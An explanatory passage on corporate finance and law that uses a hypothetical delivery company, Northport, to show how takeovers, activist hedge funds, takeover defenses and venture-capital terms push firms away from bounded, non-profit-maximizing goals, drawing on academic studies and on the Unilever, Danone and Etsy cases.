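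The model also assumes that people count harm only when they feel responsible for it. A shareholder who would vote against pollution will still pay full price for shares in a polluting company, as long as someone else made the decision to pollute. Hart and Zingales think this assumption fits the many investors who have social concerns but hold tobacco or gun stocks.

Now suppose a bidder makes an unconditional offer of $120 a share for Northport, and announces that if it wins control it will freeze out everyone else at $110. Each small shareholder faces these payoffs per share:

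| | She sells | She holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Bid fails | $120 | $100 |
| Bid succeeds | $120 | $110 |

The shareholder makes more money by selling in both cases. Her concern about the harm hardly affects her choice, because her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome and she therefore feels almost no responsibility for it. She and everyone else sell, and the bidder buys the company for $120 million and gains $30 million. This would happen even if every shareholder had a λ of 0.9 and would have voted to keep the bound. Hart and Zingales call this pressure toward the more profitable course "amoral drift."

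The result is less certain if the offer is conditional on winning a majority. Shareholders who expect the bid to fail then lose nothing by keeping their shares, so the bid has whichever outcome most shareholders expect.

Takeovers do not push companies toward bounded goals. Suppose Northport were maximizing profit and a wealthy buyer who favored bounded goals wanted to acquire and restrain it. Shareholders would want at least $150 million, but the company would be worth $100 million afterward, so the buyer would lose at least $50 million. Others who cared about the harm would prefer to let someone else bear that loss.

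This asymmetry depends partly on Hart and Zingales's assumption that preventing harm brings the buyer no lasting satisfaction. They note that in David Baron's 2007 model, where people enjoy doing good, public-spirited bidders buy dirty companies to clean them up. They also consider a shareholder who feels guilty about harm she could have stopped. She would bid if her fraction of the shares, times λ, times the damage, exceeded the lost profit. For Northport, even someone with a λ of 1 would need to own more than five-sixths of the company already, and with that many shares she would not need to bid. A billionaire might still spend $50 million on a cause, but a founder can't rely on finding one who will.

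### How takeover defenses bring back the vote

Hart and Zingales concede that the American takeover market is no longer this open. In Delaware, a bidder can no longer easily force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below its original offer. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a two-price bid in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa offered $54 a share in cash for enough of the oil company Unocal to gain control, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in securities that the court called junk bonds. The court considered this coercive and let Unocal's board fight back. It also set the enhanced-scrutiny test that craigslist's directors later failed.

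Without the lower price, Northport's shareholders have much less reason to rush. If the bidder must pay everyone $120, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed gets the same amount whether or not she sells early, and even a slight sense of responsibility could persuade her to wait. But a freeze-out at $120 prevents her from holding out for $150, so it solves much of the bidder's free-rider problem without threatening anyone. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyzed a remedy for that problem that they describe as closely related to American takeover law.

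The poison pill adds a stronger check. In *Moran v. Household International* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court let a board adopt a pill before any bidder had appeared. A bidder who cannot persuade the directors to remove the pill must replace them, which takes two annual elections if the board is staggered. Air Products won three seats on Airgas's staggered board in 2010, but that did not give it control, and the pill stayed in place.

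Boards have some room to keep a poison pill in place for longer than it takes to hold a vote. Wachter explains in *Takeover Defense When Financial Markets Are (Only) Relatively Efficient* that Delaware law recognizes an "intrinsic value" that can differ from the market price, so a board that wants to stay independent can claim, sincerely or not, that its company is worth more than the bid. Northport's directors could not easily make that claim while forbidding expansion. Against a cash offer at the same price for all shareholders, their pill would therefore probably do little more than force an election.

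When a bid is waiting, an election is close to a vote on the bid itself. This differs from a vote on policy because the shareholders receive only the bid price. In a version of Hart and Zingales's payoffs adapted to this case, shareholders who accept a price of p million dollars receive p, and society as a whole gets 150 − 60 = 90, which includes the bidder's profit. A shareholder values the sale at (1 − λ)p + 90λ and the bounded company at 100. She votes to keep the bound if λ > (p − 100)/(p − 90), so at a price of $120 million she keeps it if λ is above 2/3.

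Hart and Zingales use another test for shareholders who follow Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act. Such a shareholder refuses the bid if λ > (p − 100)/60. At a bid of $120 million, that threshold is only 1/3. The two tests give different answers because the Kantian test leaves out the bidder's $30 million profit. A shareholder who counts that profit as a benefit to society needs a higher λ to refuse.

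Under either test, the bidder can respond by paying more. The table uses the 2/3 version and assumes the bidder must win over the median shareholder.

| Median shareholder's λ | Price the bidder must beat | Most the bidder can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1/2 | $110 million | $40 million |
| 2/3 | $120 million | $30 million |
| 4/5 | $140 million | $10 million |
| 5/6 | $150 million | Nothing |

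A vote therefore makes the bound more expensive to remove, but it stops a determined bidder only if the median λ is at least 5/6, the same threshold as in the vote on policy. The Kantian test gives the same result, because the bidder's profit is zero at $150 million, so ignoring that profit makes no difference.

The outcome also depends on who votes. By Hart and Zingales's figures, institutions held about 60% of American public equity in 2017 and households held 27%. They think some amoral drift survives because many fund managers believe they have a duty to vote for the highest value, whatever their investors would prefer. Fox and Patel quote guidelines in which the asset manager BlackRock says its index funds vote solely to advance clients' financial interests. A fund that follows such a rule votes as if its λ were zero. If such funds held most of Northport's shares, a bid would win at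 any price above $100 million that they believed the company could not otherwise reach.

### Gains from breaking promises

A bidder may also profit by taking back money that a bounded company leaves with its workers, suppliers or customers. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, described a hypothetical firm with sales of $100 a year. It pays its workers $70 and spends $20 on materials, which leaves a profit of $10. With a 10% cost of capital, it is worth $100. If it overpays its workers by 5%, it loses $3.50 a year in profit and 35% of its market value. If it instead spends half its profits each year on projects worth only half what they cost, its value falls by 25%. Shleifer and Summers argued that, because payroll is so much larger than profit, takeover gains are more likely to come from paying workers and suppliers less than from ending wasteful investment.

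Those figures, in millions of dollars, could be Northport's accounts. A bidder who cut the $70 million payroll by 5% without losing any business would raise annual profit to $13.5 million and the company's value to $135 million. The bidder would have paid $120 million, so it would gain $15 million without delivering outside the region or taking the 92.5% risk of ending up with nothing. A 3.5% price rise would add the same amount to profit if no customers left. In either case, the bidder would keep the ban on expansion and drop the $10 million target.

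Shleifer and Summers explain why a company might have left that money with other people. Firms rely on implicit contracts, which are promises too hard to write down or enforce in court. A driver may spend years learning a district because she trusts the company to reward her later, and a supplier may build a warehouse that suits only one customer. Shareholders make these promises believable by appointing managers who will keep them even when breaking them would be profitable. Once the drivers and suppliers have done their part, a bidder can replace those managers, break the promises and keep the savings.

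Northport's bound could itself be a promise of this kind. If a town sold the company land cheaply because the company promised to stay local, the bound helped create part of the firm's current $100 million value, and a buyer who drops the bound still keeps the land. Hart and Zingales use Shleifer and Summers's argument as an example of amoral drift, because shareholders who would vote to honor a promise may still sell to someone who will break it.

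The same rise in a target's share price can come from different kinds of gain for the bidder. Shleifer and Summers imagined three takeovers that each raise the target's shares by 25%. In the first, an oil company lays off 10,000 workers, who immediately find equally good jobs. In the second, an airline cuts wages by 30%, so shareholders gain roughly what employees lose. In the third, a company dismisses people to whom it had promised jobs for life and closes factories that whole towns depend on, and workers elsewhere begin to trust their own employers less. Shleifer and Summers were more tentative about how much this loss of trust harms the economy. Their payroll calculations show that redistribution could explain large takeover gains, but not how often it has.

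### Shareholders who still care after selling

In Hart and Zingales's model, individual shareholders feel almost no responsibility because none of them expects to affect the result. *(Ir)responsible Takeovers* (Bond and Levit, 2025) models a takeover with a limited number of shareholders, any of whom might decide the result. The bidder's offer is conditional on winning control, and shareholders who do not sell can keep their shares.

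Levit and Bond's summary of *(Ir)responsible Takeovers* uses the oil company BP as an example. They suppose that BP's shares trade at $32 and that an acquirer could raise them to $42 by abandoning the company's move away from fossil fuels. Each shareholder dislikes the extra emissions as much as losing $15 a share. An offer of $40 tempts shareholders to ignore the emissions, since one person's decision has little effect. But they can also keep their shares, which would be worth $42 after a takeover. If they care about the emissions whether or not they own BP, they hold out and reject any price the acquirer would be willing to pay.

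Removing Northport's bound adds $50 million of value and $60 million of harm, so it makes shareholders worse off by their own standards if they give harm a weight above 5/6. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and they would still care about the harm after selling. At any price below $150, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better by keeping her share, and one who thinks her sale might decide the outcome has a further reason not to sell. The bid therefore fails, and Grossman and Hart's free-rider problem protects the bound.

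The 2025 version of the paper described this outcome as socially efficient. The revised version, *(Ir)responsible Takeovers* (Bond and Levit, 2026), measures success mainly by shareholders' own welfare, which matches society's only when shareholders give harm nearly full weight. In Northport's case, if the weight were 0.7, shareholders would count only $42 million of the harm and see the takeover as worthwhile, although society as a whole would lose $10 million.

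The outcome reverses if shareholders care about harm only while they own the company. With a weight of 0.9, a shareholder who kept her share after the takeover would value it at $150 less $54 for the harm, or $96. If she sold, she would stop counting the harm. A bid of $101 would therefore persuade everyone to sell, and the bidder would gain $49 million, far more than it could from shareholders who cared only about money and refused to sell for less than $150. A vote on the sale would not preserve the bound either, because these shareholders do not count harm that happens after they sell.

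Fox and Patel suspect that many real investors are like this. They argue that a shareholder's special concern about her own company comes from owning it, since the harm is the same whoever holds the shares, and that it ends when she sells. They add that shareholders can easily see the premium but may not know what the bidder plans. If they are right, a founder gains little protection by selling shares to people who want a clean conscience, and might do better with people who would object to the expansion even if they owned no shares.

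Even these more committed shareholders can help a bidder if they are too few to block the bid. Bond and Levit show that when the committed shareholders refuse to sell, each remaining profit-minded shareholder becomes more likely to decide the outcome. The profit-minded shareholders then have less reason to free ride, so the bidder can buy their shares for less.

Borrowing can weaken the protection too. In a leveraged buyout, the bidder borrows against the target and leaves the target to repay the debt, so anyone who kept shares bears part of the cost. Bond and Levit assume that the law allows this as long as the remaining shares are worth no less than before the bid. For Northport, that would permit $50 million of debt, which would cut the value of a share that its owner kept from $150 to $100 and remove most of the reason to hold out. But lenders might hesitate to finance an expansion that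 will probably leave the company worthless. They would much prefer a buyer who planned to stay in the region, cut wages and repay them out of a steady profit.

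## What takeovers and activist investors have done to company goals

If Hart and Zingales are right about amoral drift, real companies should show signs of it. Economists can't observe a company's goal directly, so they look for indirect evidence. Some study which companies hostile bidders choose, and others study what managers do once a law shields them from those bidders. Newer studies follow companies after the arrival of an activist investor, a fund that buys a minority stake and campaigns for changes in strategy, payouts or management.

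### Which companies hostile bidders choose

If Manne is right, hostile bidders should target companies that would earn more under better managers. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers*, looked for this pattern among 454 listed companies from the 1980 Fortune 500. Buyers acquired 82 of them between 1981 and 1985. The study classed 40 of those deals as hostile because the target's board either resisted the first bid or had not agreed to it.

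The main measure was Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its tangible assets. It averaged 0.85 across the sample and 0.80 for friendly targets, but only 0.52 for hostile ones. Hostile targets were also older than other companies and seem to have grown more slowly.

Morck and colleagues found that the targets' low valuations came largely from the industries they were in, so the valuations support Manne less than they first appear to. A bidder may want to close or sell plants in a declining industry faster than the current managers would, even if those managers are no worse than their rivals.

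British evidence is less favorable to Manne. Franks and Mayer (1996), in *Hostile takeovers and the correction of managerial failure*, studied hostile takeovers in the United Kingdom in 1985 and 1986. Bidders paid high premiums and many directors left afterward, but there was little sign that the targets had performed badly before the bids. Franks and Mayer concluded that boards had resisted because they opposed the bidder's plans for the assets or wanted better terms. In a large study of operating and stock returns, *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?*, Agrawal and Jaffe (2003) also found little evidence of poor performance before acquisition, even in the takeovers most likely to have been aimed at bad managers.

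These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Tobin's q depends on the share price, which reflects what investors expect, so a company in a declining industry can have respectable past profits and a low q. A summary of the British research, reported by Rodgers (1996) in *Hostile bids `fail to boost business efficiency'*, fits this explanation. The targets' past records were about average, but there was some evidence that bidders were reacting to poor prospects.

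Whether takeover targets look like weak performers also depends on which years are measured. Cosh and Guest (2001), in *The Long-Run Performance of Hostile Takeovers*, compared the targets of 64 British hostile takeovers from 1985 to 1996 with companies of similar size in the same industries. Averaged over the three years before the takeover, the targets were about as profitable as the others. But their return on assets fell from 3.6 percentage points above the comparison group two years before the takeover to more than 4 points below it in the final year. Martin and McConnell (1991), in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover*, did find weak performers among American targets, specifically those whose top manager lost the job after the takeover.

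A bidder could profit from a bounded company by removing its bound, and none of these measures captures that gain. Suppose Northport has steady profits and a market value of $100 million, and its vans and depots would cost $50 million to replace. Its q would be 2, and it would look like a poor target by every test above, yet removing the bound would still add $50 million to its value. Average or good performance therefore gives a bounded company little protection against a takeover.

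A company usually loses its independence once a hostile contest starts. *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s* (Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) examined all 62 American hostile contests of $50 million or more between 1984 and 1986. Buyers acquired 50 of the targets, and 12 remained independent.

Cosh and Guest found little support in Britain for Shleifer and Summers's suspicion that bidders profit mainly by paying workers less. Return on assets, adjusted for earlier profitability, rose by 4.9 percentage points a year after hostile takeovers. The gain came from higher profit margins, alongside sales of assets, while labor cost per employee barely changed. The hostility itself may not have caused the improvement, because it was no longer significant once the analysis included several other features of the deals, such as whether the bidder paid in cash.

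### Companies run by their founders

The figures on founders in Morck and colleagues' study are probably more useful to someone judging a bounded company. A member of the founding family helped run 24% of the sampled companies but only 10% of the hostile targets. Leaving out buyouts by a company's own managers, the five-year chances of acquisition were:

| | Hostile | Friendly | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
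| Founding family in management | 2.7% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| No founding family in management | 8.5% | 5.8% | 14.3% |

Founder-run companies were much less likely than others to face a hostile takeover, but they changed owners about as often. Outside buyers acquired 14 of them in friendly deals, and in 11 of those the founder or the family wanted to leave the business. A founder's limit on the company's goals may therefore be most at risk when the founder retires. craigslist's owners had a similar worry, that eBay might buy shares from their heirs.

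### What managers do when the threat weakens

If managers maximize profit because they fear a takeover, they should behave differently once that fear fades. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using the business combination laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. For three to five years, these laws stop a bidder who has bought a large stake from merging with the target or selling its assets, unless the board approved in advance. Many bidders in the 1980s planned to repay their loans by selling parts of the target, so the laws made hostile bids harder to finance.

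Each state's law applies to companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. If a Delaware corporation and a California corporation each owned a factory in New York, both factories would be in the same local economy, but only the Delaware corporation would have gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this sort of comparison using about 224,000 annual factory records from 1976 to 1995.

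Wages at the protected companies rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. Managers closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, so the companies' overall size stayed about the same. Productivity and return on capital fell.

Bertrand and Mullainathan thought the results matched the economist John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life" better than they matched many economists' assumption that unsupervised managers would build empires. On this view, comfortable managers avoid opening factories because it is hard work and avoid closing them because it is unpleasant.

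This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a company to stay small, because it suggests that some of the pressure to expand comes from outside. But managers who are sheltered from takeovers and choose a quiet life might still miss the $10 million annual profit that Northport's mandate requires. With the $70 million payroll used earlier, a 1% raise that brought in no extra business would cut profit to $9.3 million. Whoever protects Northport from bidders would need another way to make its managers meet the target.

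### Objections to the quiet-life study

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that studies built on these laws often compare the wrong periods and the wrong companies. Their earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2015), gives Massachusetts as an example. The state passed its business combination law in July 1989, so a researcher would normally treat earlier years as unprotected. But from 1976 until a U.S. Supreme Court decision in June 1982, an older state law had given Massachusetts companies even stronger protection. Companies were therefore most protected during nearly half of the "before" period. Thirty-seven other states had similar older laws.

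Lobbying is another difficulty for the design, which assumes that the laws were passed for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that single companies often pushed the laws through, and that people called Arizona's the "Greyhound Bill" because the bus company's executives had virtually written it. They thought this helped their case, since most of the companies covered had played no part. They also found no significant wage effect in the year before a law passed. Karpoff and Wittry reply that the companies that lobbied are still in the data and can drive the results.

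To see how much this mattered, Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests from eight earlier studies, covering seven outcomes such as return on assets, capital spending and debt. When they accounted for the other laws, companies' own defenses, key court decisions and lobbying, the effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant for four of the seven outcomes. For five of the seven, the effect came mainly from the companies that had lobbied. Among companies that already had takeover defenses, none of the seven effects was significant.

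Wages and factory openings were not among those outcomes, so Karpoff and Wittry did not overturn the quiet-life result, though they did weaken the method behind it. They think researchers can still use the laws if they add the right controls. Until someone does that for the factory data, the quiet-life result is a plausible account of what sheltered managers do, but an unreliable basis for predicting how much a given company would change.

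### How rare hostile takeovers have become

*Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014) counts completed takeovers of listed American companies from 1965 to 2013, excluding banks, utilities, railroads and airlines. The share that were hostile fell from 40% in 1967 to about 5% in 2013. A listed company's chance of being taken over by a hostile bidder in a given year peaked at 0.52% in 1973 and stayed between roughly zero and 0.10% from 1995 to 2013. The sample averages about 4,000 companies a year, so 0.10% is about four hostile takeovers.

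Takeover defenses probably explain only part of the decline in hostile bids. Cosh and Guest point out that these bids also became less common in Britain in the early 1990s, although British companies had not gained poison pills or the protection of similar state laws. Cain and colleagues found that hostile takeovers became more likely after courts and legislatures approved the poison pill. They suggest that, with clear rules, bidders knew exactly which obstacles they had to overcome.

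Activist campaigns are far more common than takeovers. Brav, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Governance by Persuasion*, collected 4,657 campaigns by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2018, an average of 186 a year. The comparison is rough because it counts attempted campaigns but only completed takeovers, and neither set of figures reaches 2025 or 2026. But the gap is so wide that a listed company with a bounded goal should probably prepare for an activist first.

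### What activist funds change

An activist can influence a company without buying all of it. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006 and found that the typical fund's stake peaked at about 9.1%. A stake that size in Northport would cost $9.1 million. The fund then needs other shareholders' votes, or a board that expects to lose a vote. Funds were openly hostile in less than 30% of cases, and they got at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds.

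The usual target was profitable but had a low share price relative to the book value of its assets. It paid out less than similar companies, paid its chief executive more and had more takeover defenses. So defenses that deter bidders don't seem to keep activists away. Brav and colleagues measured these changes afterward:

| Outcome | Average change |
|---|---|
| Share price around the announcement | Up about 7% after allowing for the market |
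| Dividends and buybacks | Up 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of market value a year |
| Operating profit before depreciation, relative to assets | Up 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points after two years |
| Chief executive's annual pay | Down about $1 million |
| Chief executive turnover | Up almost 10 percentage points in the following year |

The share price rose most, by about 8.5%, when the fund wanted the company sold. Demands for a narrower business strategy added about 6%. Demands about debt, dividends or the board had no clear effect. Northport already pays out its profit and runs a single business, so an activist would have little to ask for except expansion or a sale. A sale is the easier request, because the fund gets cash and the buyer takes the 92.5% risk of ending up with nothing. It is also more dangerous for the bound, because a cash sale would trigger the *Revlon* duty.

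Activism often leads to a takeover bid. Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani (2015), in *Activism Mergers*, found that companies targeted by activist funds were six to eight times as likely to receive a bid as companies in which the same funds held shares passively.

An activist campaign is in one respect less threatening to a limit on a company's goals than a tender offer is, because shareholders keep their shares and vote on the policy itself. Hart and Zingales's test for a policy vote therefore applies. Much then depends on the large index funds. The 2022 review by Brav and colleagues describes these funds as friendlier to management than other investors on average, but quick to respond to poor performance. Their attitude particularly affects which companies activists target and whether boards settle.

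The same review also reports that ordinary employees did not lose out, although they did not share in shareholders' gains. Two studies found that target companies' emissions fell. These findings suggest that activists do not simply push costs onto other people. Other companies in the same industry also changed their policies without facing a campaign themselves, which suggests that a company with bounded goals might begin to drift from them when an activist targets a rival.

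### Whether activists cause the improvement

Activists choose their targets, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without them. Suppose a delivery company's profit drops from $10 million to $6 million because of a harsh winter, and a fund buys in while the shares are cheap. The next year's weather is normal and profit returns to $10 million. Compared with a rival that earned $10 million every year, the company seems to have gained $4 million from the fund's arrival. The right comparison is with a company that had the same bad winter and no activist.

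deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, made a comparison closer to that one. When they matched targets with suitable companies, the improvement in operating performance disappeared, and they attributed earlier findings to unusual trends before the activist arrived. Long-run stock returns did not differ significantly from zero.

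Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, tested the opposite complaint, that activists raise short-term performance but harm the company in the long term. They followed targets for five years and found no support for this claim, even when activists had campaigned to limit investment. Their results are compatible with those of deHaan and colleagues if activism has little effect on the typical company's long-run performance. The 2022 review is more favorable to activists, but it acknowledges that the standard comparison probably mixes a fund's skill at picking shares with the effect of its campaign.

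This dispute matters less for a company's goal than for its profits. Profits may recover anyway, but a special dividend, a sale or a new chief executive requires a decision, and companies often make these decisions during a campaign that demands them. Activists also target companies that were already likely to change their chief executive, so they don't cause every departure. Still, a fund can change who sets a company's goal without making the company more profitable.

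### Unilever, Danone and Etsy

Three well-known companies changed course after pressure from a bidder or an activist investor. Each had an aim broader than profit, but none had a bounded goal. People retell these cases because the companies changed course, so they can't show how often companies resist such pressure.

In 2010 Unilever, the maker of Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, adopted its Sustainable Living Plan, which aimed to double the size of the business while halving the environmental footprint of its products. In February 2017 the American food company Kraft Heinz proposed to buy Unilever for about $143 billion. One of Kraft Heinz's main backers was 3G Capital, an investment firm known for severe cost cutting. Unilever refused, and Kraft Heinz withdrew two days after the approach became public.

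Less than seven weeks later, Unilever set a target of a 20% operating margin by 2020, up from about 16% in 2016. It also announced a €5 billion share buyback, a higher dividend and the sale of its margarine business, while keeping its Sustainable Living Plan.

Unilever's old goal was not bounded, since half of it was a growth target. The new margin target wasn't bounded either, because Unilever never suggested that it would stop trying to raise its margin once it reached 20%. Unilever said the episode had shown the need to capture value more quickly, so the bid had some influence. But the company had started a cost-cutting program in 2016, and packaged-food companies in general were struggling to grow. The bid probably made the change faster and larger, but some version of the change might have happened anyway.

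Danone, the French yogurt and bottled-water company, had more formal protection. In June 2020 its shareholders voted almost unanimously to write social and environmental aims into its articles of association, under a new French legal status for companies with a mission. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, was the best-known advocate of the change. Within months, two investment firms with small stakes, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners (which held about 3%), were campaigning for new leadership. The board first agreed to split Faber's two jobs, then removed him from both in March 2021.

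Danone kept its mission and its legal status after Faber left. Its next strategy, in 2022, focused on restoring sales growth and making profit grow faster than sales. Danone's stated purpose, to bring health through food to as many people as possible, has no natural limit, and Faber had set profit-margin targets himself. There were also ordinary reasons to replace him. Danone's shares had lagged behind those of Nestlé and Unilever, the pandemic had hurt sales of bottled water in restaurants, and his plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs had divided the company. The case is weak evidence that investors punished Danone for its social mission, but it shows that a goal can stay in a company's articles after its main defender has gone.

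Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, changed the most. It held a certificate from the nonprofit B Lab for meeting social and environmental standards, and kept it when it listed its shares in 2015. In 2017 the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital disclosed a stake of about 2% and called on Etsy to cut costs and consider a sale. That May, Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, a member of its board. The company cut about a fifth of its staff over the next few months and concentrated on increasing sales through the site. Later that year it decided to give up the certificate, because keeping it would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation.

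Etsy's old mission was to change commerce to build a more fulfilling and lasting world. A company could pursue that forever, and Etsy had always wanted to grow. It had also lost money in 2016 while its costs rose quickly, and Amazon had opened a rival store for handmade goods. Even without pressure from an activist, the board might well have replaced the chief executive. The losses are a less convincing explanation for giving up the certificate, although the legal requirement would have forced Etsy to make some choice about it anyway.

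None of the three companies had shareholders with the kind of majority control that protected craigslist's free ads.

### Signs of pressure on a listed company's goal

Someone watching a listed company from outside can look for these signs, roughly in the order in which they would appear:

- The founder, or the chief executive most closely tied to the goal, is nearing retirement and has no successor who both shares the goal and holds enough stock to defend it.
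- The shares are cheap relative to the company's assets, and analysts have begun to publish estimates of what it would be worth under a different strategy. For Northport, that would mean a broker's note with the $150 million figure in it.
- An activist targets a similar company, and managers start to adopt the changes demanded there.
- A fund files a Schedule 13D, the form an American investor must submit after buying more than 5% of a company with the aim of influencing it. Brav and colleagues found that the price and trading volume of the target's shares began to rise one to ten days before the filing.
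- The board announces a strategic review, hires bankers or gives the fund a seat. Any of these can come before a sale.
- Managers add a margin or growth target beside the old goal, as Unilever did. The warning is stronger if their bonuses depend only on the new target.
- The board replaces the chief executive and says that the mission has not changed. The next budget is a better guide than the announcement. If Northport's new managers set aside money for a depot outside the region, the board has already dropped the ban on expansion.

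## What different investors need from growth

A private company can avoid bidders and activist funds by refusing to sell them shares. Its goal is at greater risk when it needs money, because investors can make expansion a condition of funding. How investors get paid determines whether they want that expansion. A bank that wants its loan repaid needs much less growth from a company than a fund whose returns come from a few very large successes.

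### How a venture fund makes its money

According to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023), venture capital funds usually raise money from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions to buy stakes in young private companies. The fund's managers usually take an annual fee of 2% of its assets, plus 20% of its profits. A fund typically lasts ten years, and by then the managers must have sold every stake, either to a company that buys the whole business or on the stock market. Because finding companies and selling the stakes both take time, each company has only about five or six years to grow.

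A $200 million fund that pays the 2% annual fee on the full amount for ten years pays $40 million in fees, which leaves $160 million to invest. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that the firms marketed their funds with an average target of 3.5 times investors' money. To reach that target, the fund has to turn its $160 million into $700 million, or about 4.4 times what it invests, before the managers take their share of the profit.

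Most of the fund's companies will not come close. The surveyed investors reported that 24% of their past investments had lost money, 19% had returned one to two times the sum invested, and only 9% had returned more than ten times. Suppose the fund puts $16 million into each of ten companies. If five return nothing and four return $32 million each, the tenth has to return $572 million, or about 36 times the sum invested in it.

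Nobody knows in advance which company will be the tenth, so the managers want every company to have some chance of repaying a large part of the fund by itself. A company that is certain to return its $16 million and no more takes one of only ten places. Gompers and colleagues found that investors who set a target multiple for each deal required 5.5 times their money on average. Those who specialized in the youngest companies required 7.5 times, and those who invested at later stages required 3.2 times.

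### What Northport is worth to each investor

Suppose Northport needs $15 million to replace its worn-out vans, and a $200 million fund offers the money for 15% of the shares. With the new vans, the company would be worth $100 million under its bounded plan, or $2 billion if expansion succeeds.

Under the bounded plan, the fund's stake is worth $15 million for certain. Under expansion, the stake has a 7.5% chance of being worth $300 million (15% of $2 billion), which is one and a half times the whole fund. On average that is worth 0.075 × $300 million = $22.5 million. The fund therefore prefers expansion, even though it would lose its entire investment 92.5% of the time.

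A bank that had lent Northport $20 million would prefer that it stay bounded, because the bounded company can repay the loan in full. If the company expands, the bank gets $20 million in the 7.5% of cases where expansion succeeds and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.5 million. The bank gets the same $20 million whether the company ends up worth $2 billion or just manages to pay its debts.

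A return cap makes a shareholder's preferences more like the bank's. If the fund can take out at most three times its $15 million investment, a successful expansion pays it $45 million instead of $300 million. Since 7.5% of $45 million is only about $3.4 million, the fund now prefers the bounded plan.

| Investor's claim | Bounded plan | If expansion succeeds | Expansion on average | Preferred plan |
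|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the shares | $15 million | $300 million | $22.5 million | Expansion |
| $20 million loan | $20 million | $20 million | $1.5 million | Bounded |
| 15% of the shares, capped at 3 times | $15 million | $45 million | $3.4 million | Bounded |
| 15% of the shares, capped at 100 times | $15 million | $300 million | $22.5 million | Expansion |

The fund's best possible outcome is 20 times its money, so a cap of 100 times, which OpenAI set for its first outside investors, would not limit its return. A cap of 15 times would, but the fund would still prefer expansion. It would stop preferring expansion only if the cap fell below about 13.3 times, because 0.075 × 13.3 is roughly 1.

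A cap changes the preferences only of the investor who accepts it. If the fund stops at $45 million, the rest of the $2 billion goes to Northport's other shareholders, who then gain more from expansion. Debt also makes expansion more attractive to shareholders. With a $20 million loan outstanding, the shareholders together own $80 million under the bounded plan and an average of 0.075 × $1.98 billion = $148.5 million if they expand. Their gain from expanding rises from $50 million to $68.5 million because the bank bears part of the loss. A lender that understands this will insist on terms that forbid expansion without its consent, and those terms protect the bound for as long as the loan lasts.

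The most important thing the example leaves out is time, since it treats the $2 billion as if it arrived at once. If success took six years, an investor who wants 10% a year would value that $300 million at about $169 million today, and a 7.5% chance of it at $12.7 million, which is less than the $15 million from the bounded plan. Expansion would be the better bet only if it paid off within about four years.

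The example also leaves out the income from the bounded plan. The fund's share of Northport's profit is $1.5 million a year, a steady 10% return on its investment. That would suit many pension funds, but the venture capitalists whom Gompers and colleagues surveyed required an average of 31% a year. The fund also has to sell its stake by the end of the fund's life, however good the dividends are. Few people want to buy 15% of a private delivery company that will never grow, so the fund's managers may press Northport to sell the whole business.

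The managers' pay gives them another reason to favor expansion. If the rest of the fund breaks even, selling the Northport stake for the $15 million it cost would leave them no profit to share. A successful expansion would pay them 20% of a $285 million profit, or $57 million, while a failed one would lose $15 million of other people's money. They might choose expansion even when a patient investor with the same stake would not.

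### How investors enforce their preference

A 15% stake in ordinary (common) shares would not let the fund change Northport's mandate. Venture funds usually buy preferred stock instead, which carries extra rights that they negotiate before they invest. One is the liquidation preference, which entitles them to a set sum from a sale, usually at least their original investment, before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

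This preference reduces the fund's loss if a risky plan fails. Suppose we change the example so that a failed expansion leaves behind vans and depots worth $20 million. The fund would take the first $15 million and the other shareholders would get the remaining $5 million. The fund would then risk almost nothing by expanding, while the founders would risk most of their $85 million holding.

Board seats give investors a say in a company's plan. In the survey, about 60% of venture capitalists said they were in touch with their companies at least once a week, and venture capitalists gave strategic guidance to 87% of their companies. A fund with three of five seats can change the company's mandate unless the charter itself limits the company's goals, while a fund with one seat can only argue for a change.

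Redemption rights let investors demand their original money back after a set date. If Northport's fund did so, the company would owe a year and a half of profit at once, and might have to accept a new investor's terms to raise it. Delaware law limits these rights. In a 2010 case about the software consultancy ThoughtWorks, Vice Chancellor Laster held that investors could not force a company to redeem their shares with money it could not safely spare.

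A drag-along right goes further by letting a specified group of shareholders force everyone else to join a sale. Northport's founders can still block the sale if it needs the approval of most of the common stock. But if approval from the preferred holders and the board is enough, a fund nearing the end of its ten years could sell the company to a buyer who plans to expand.

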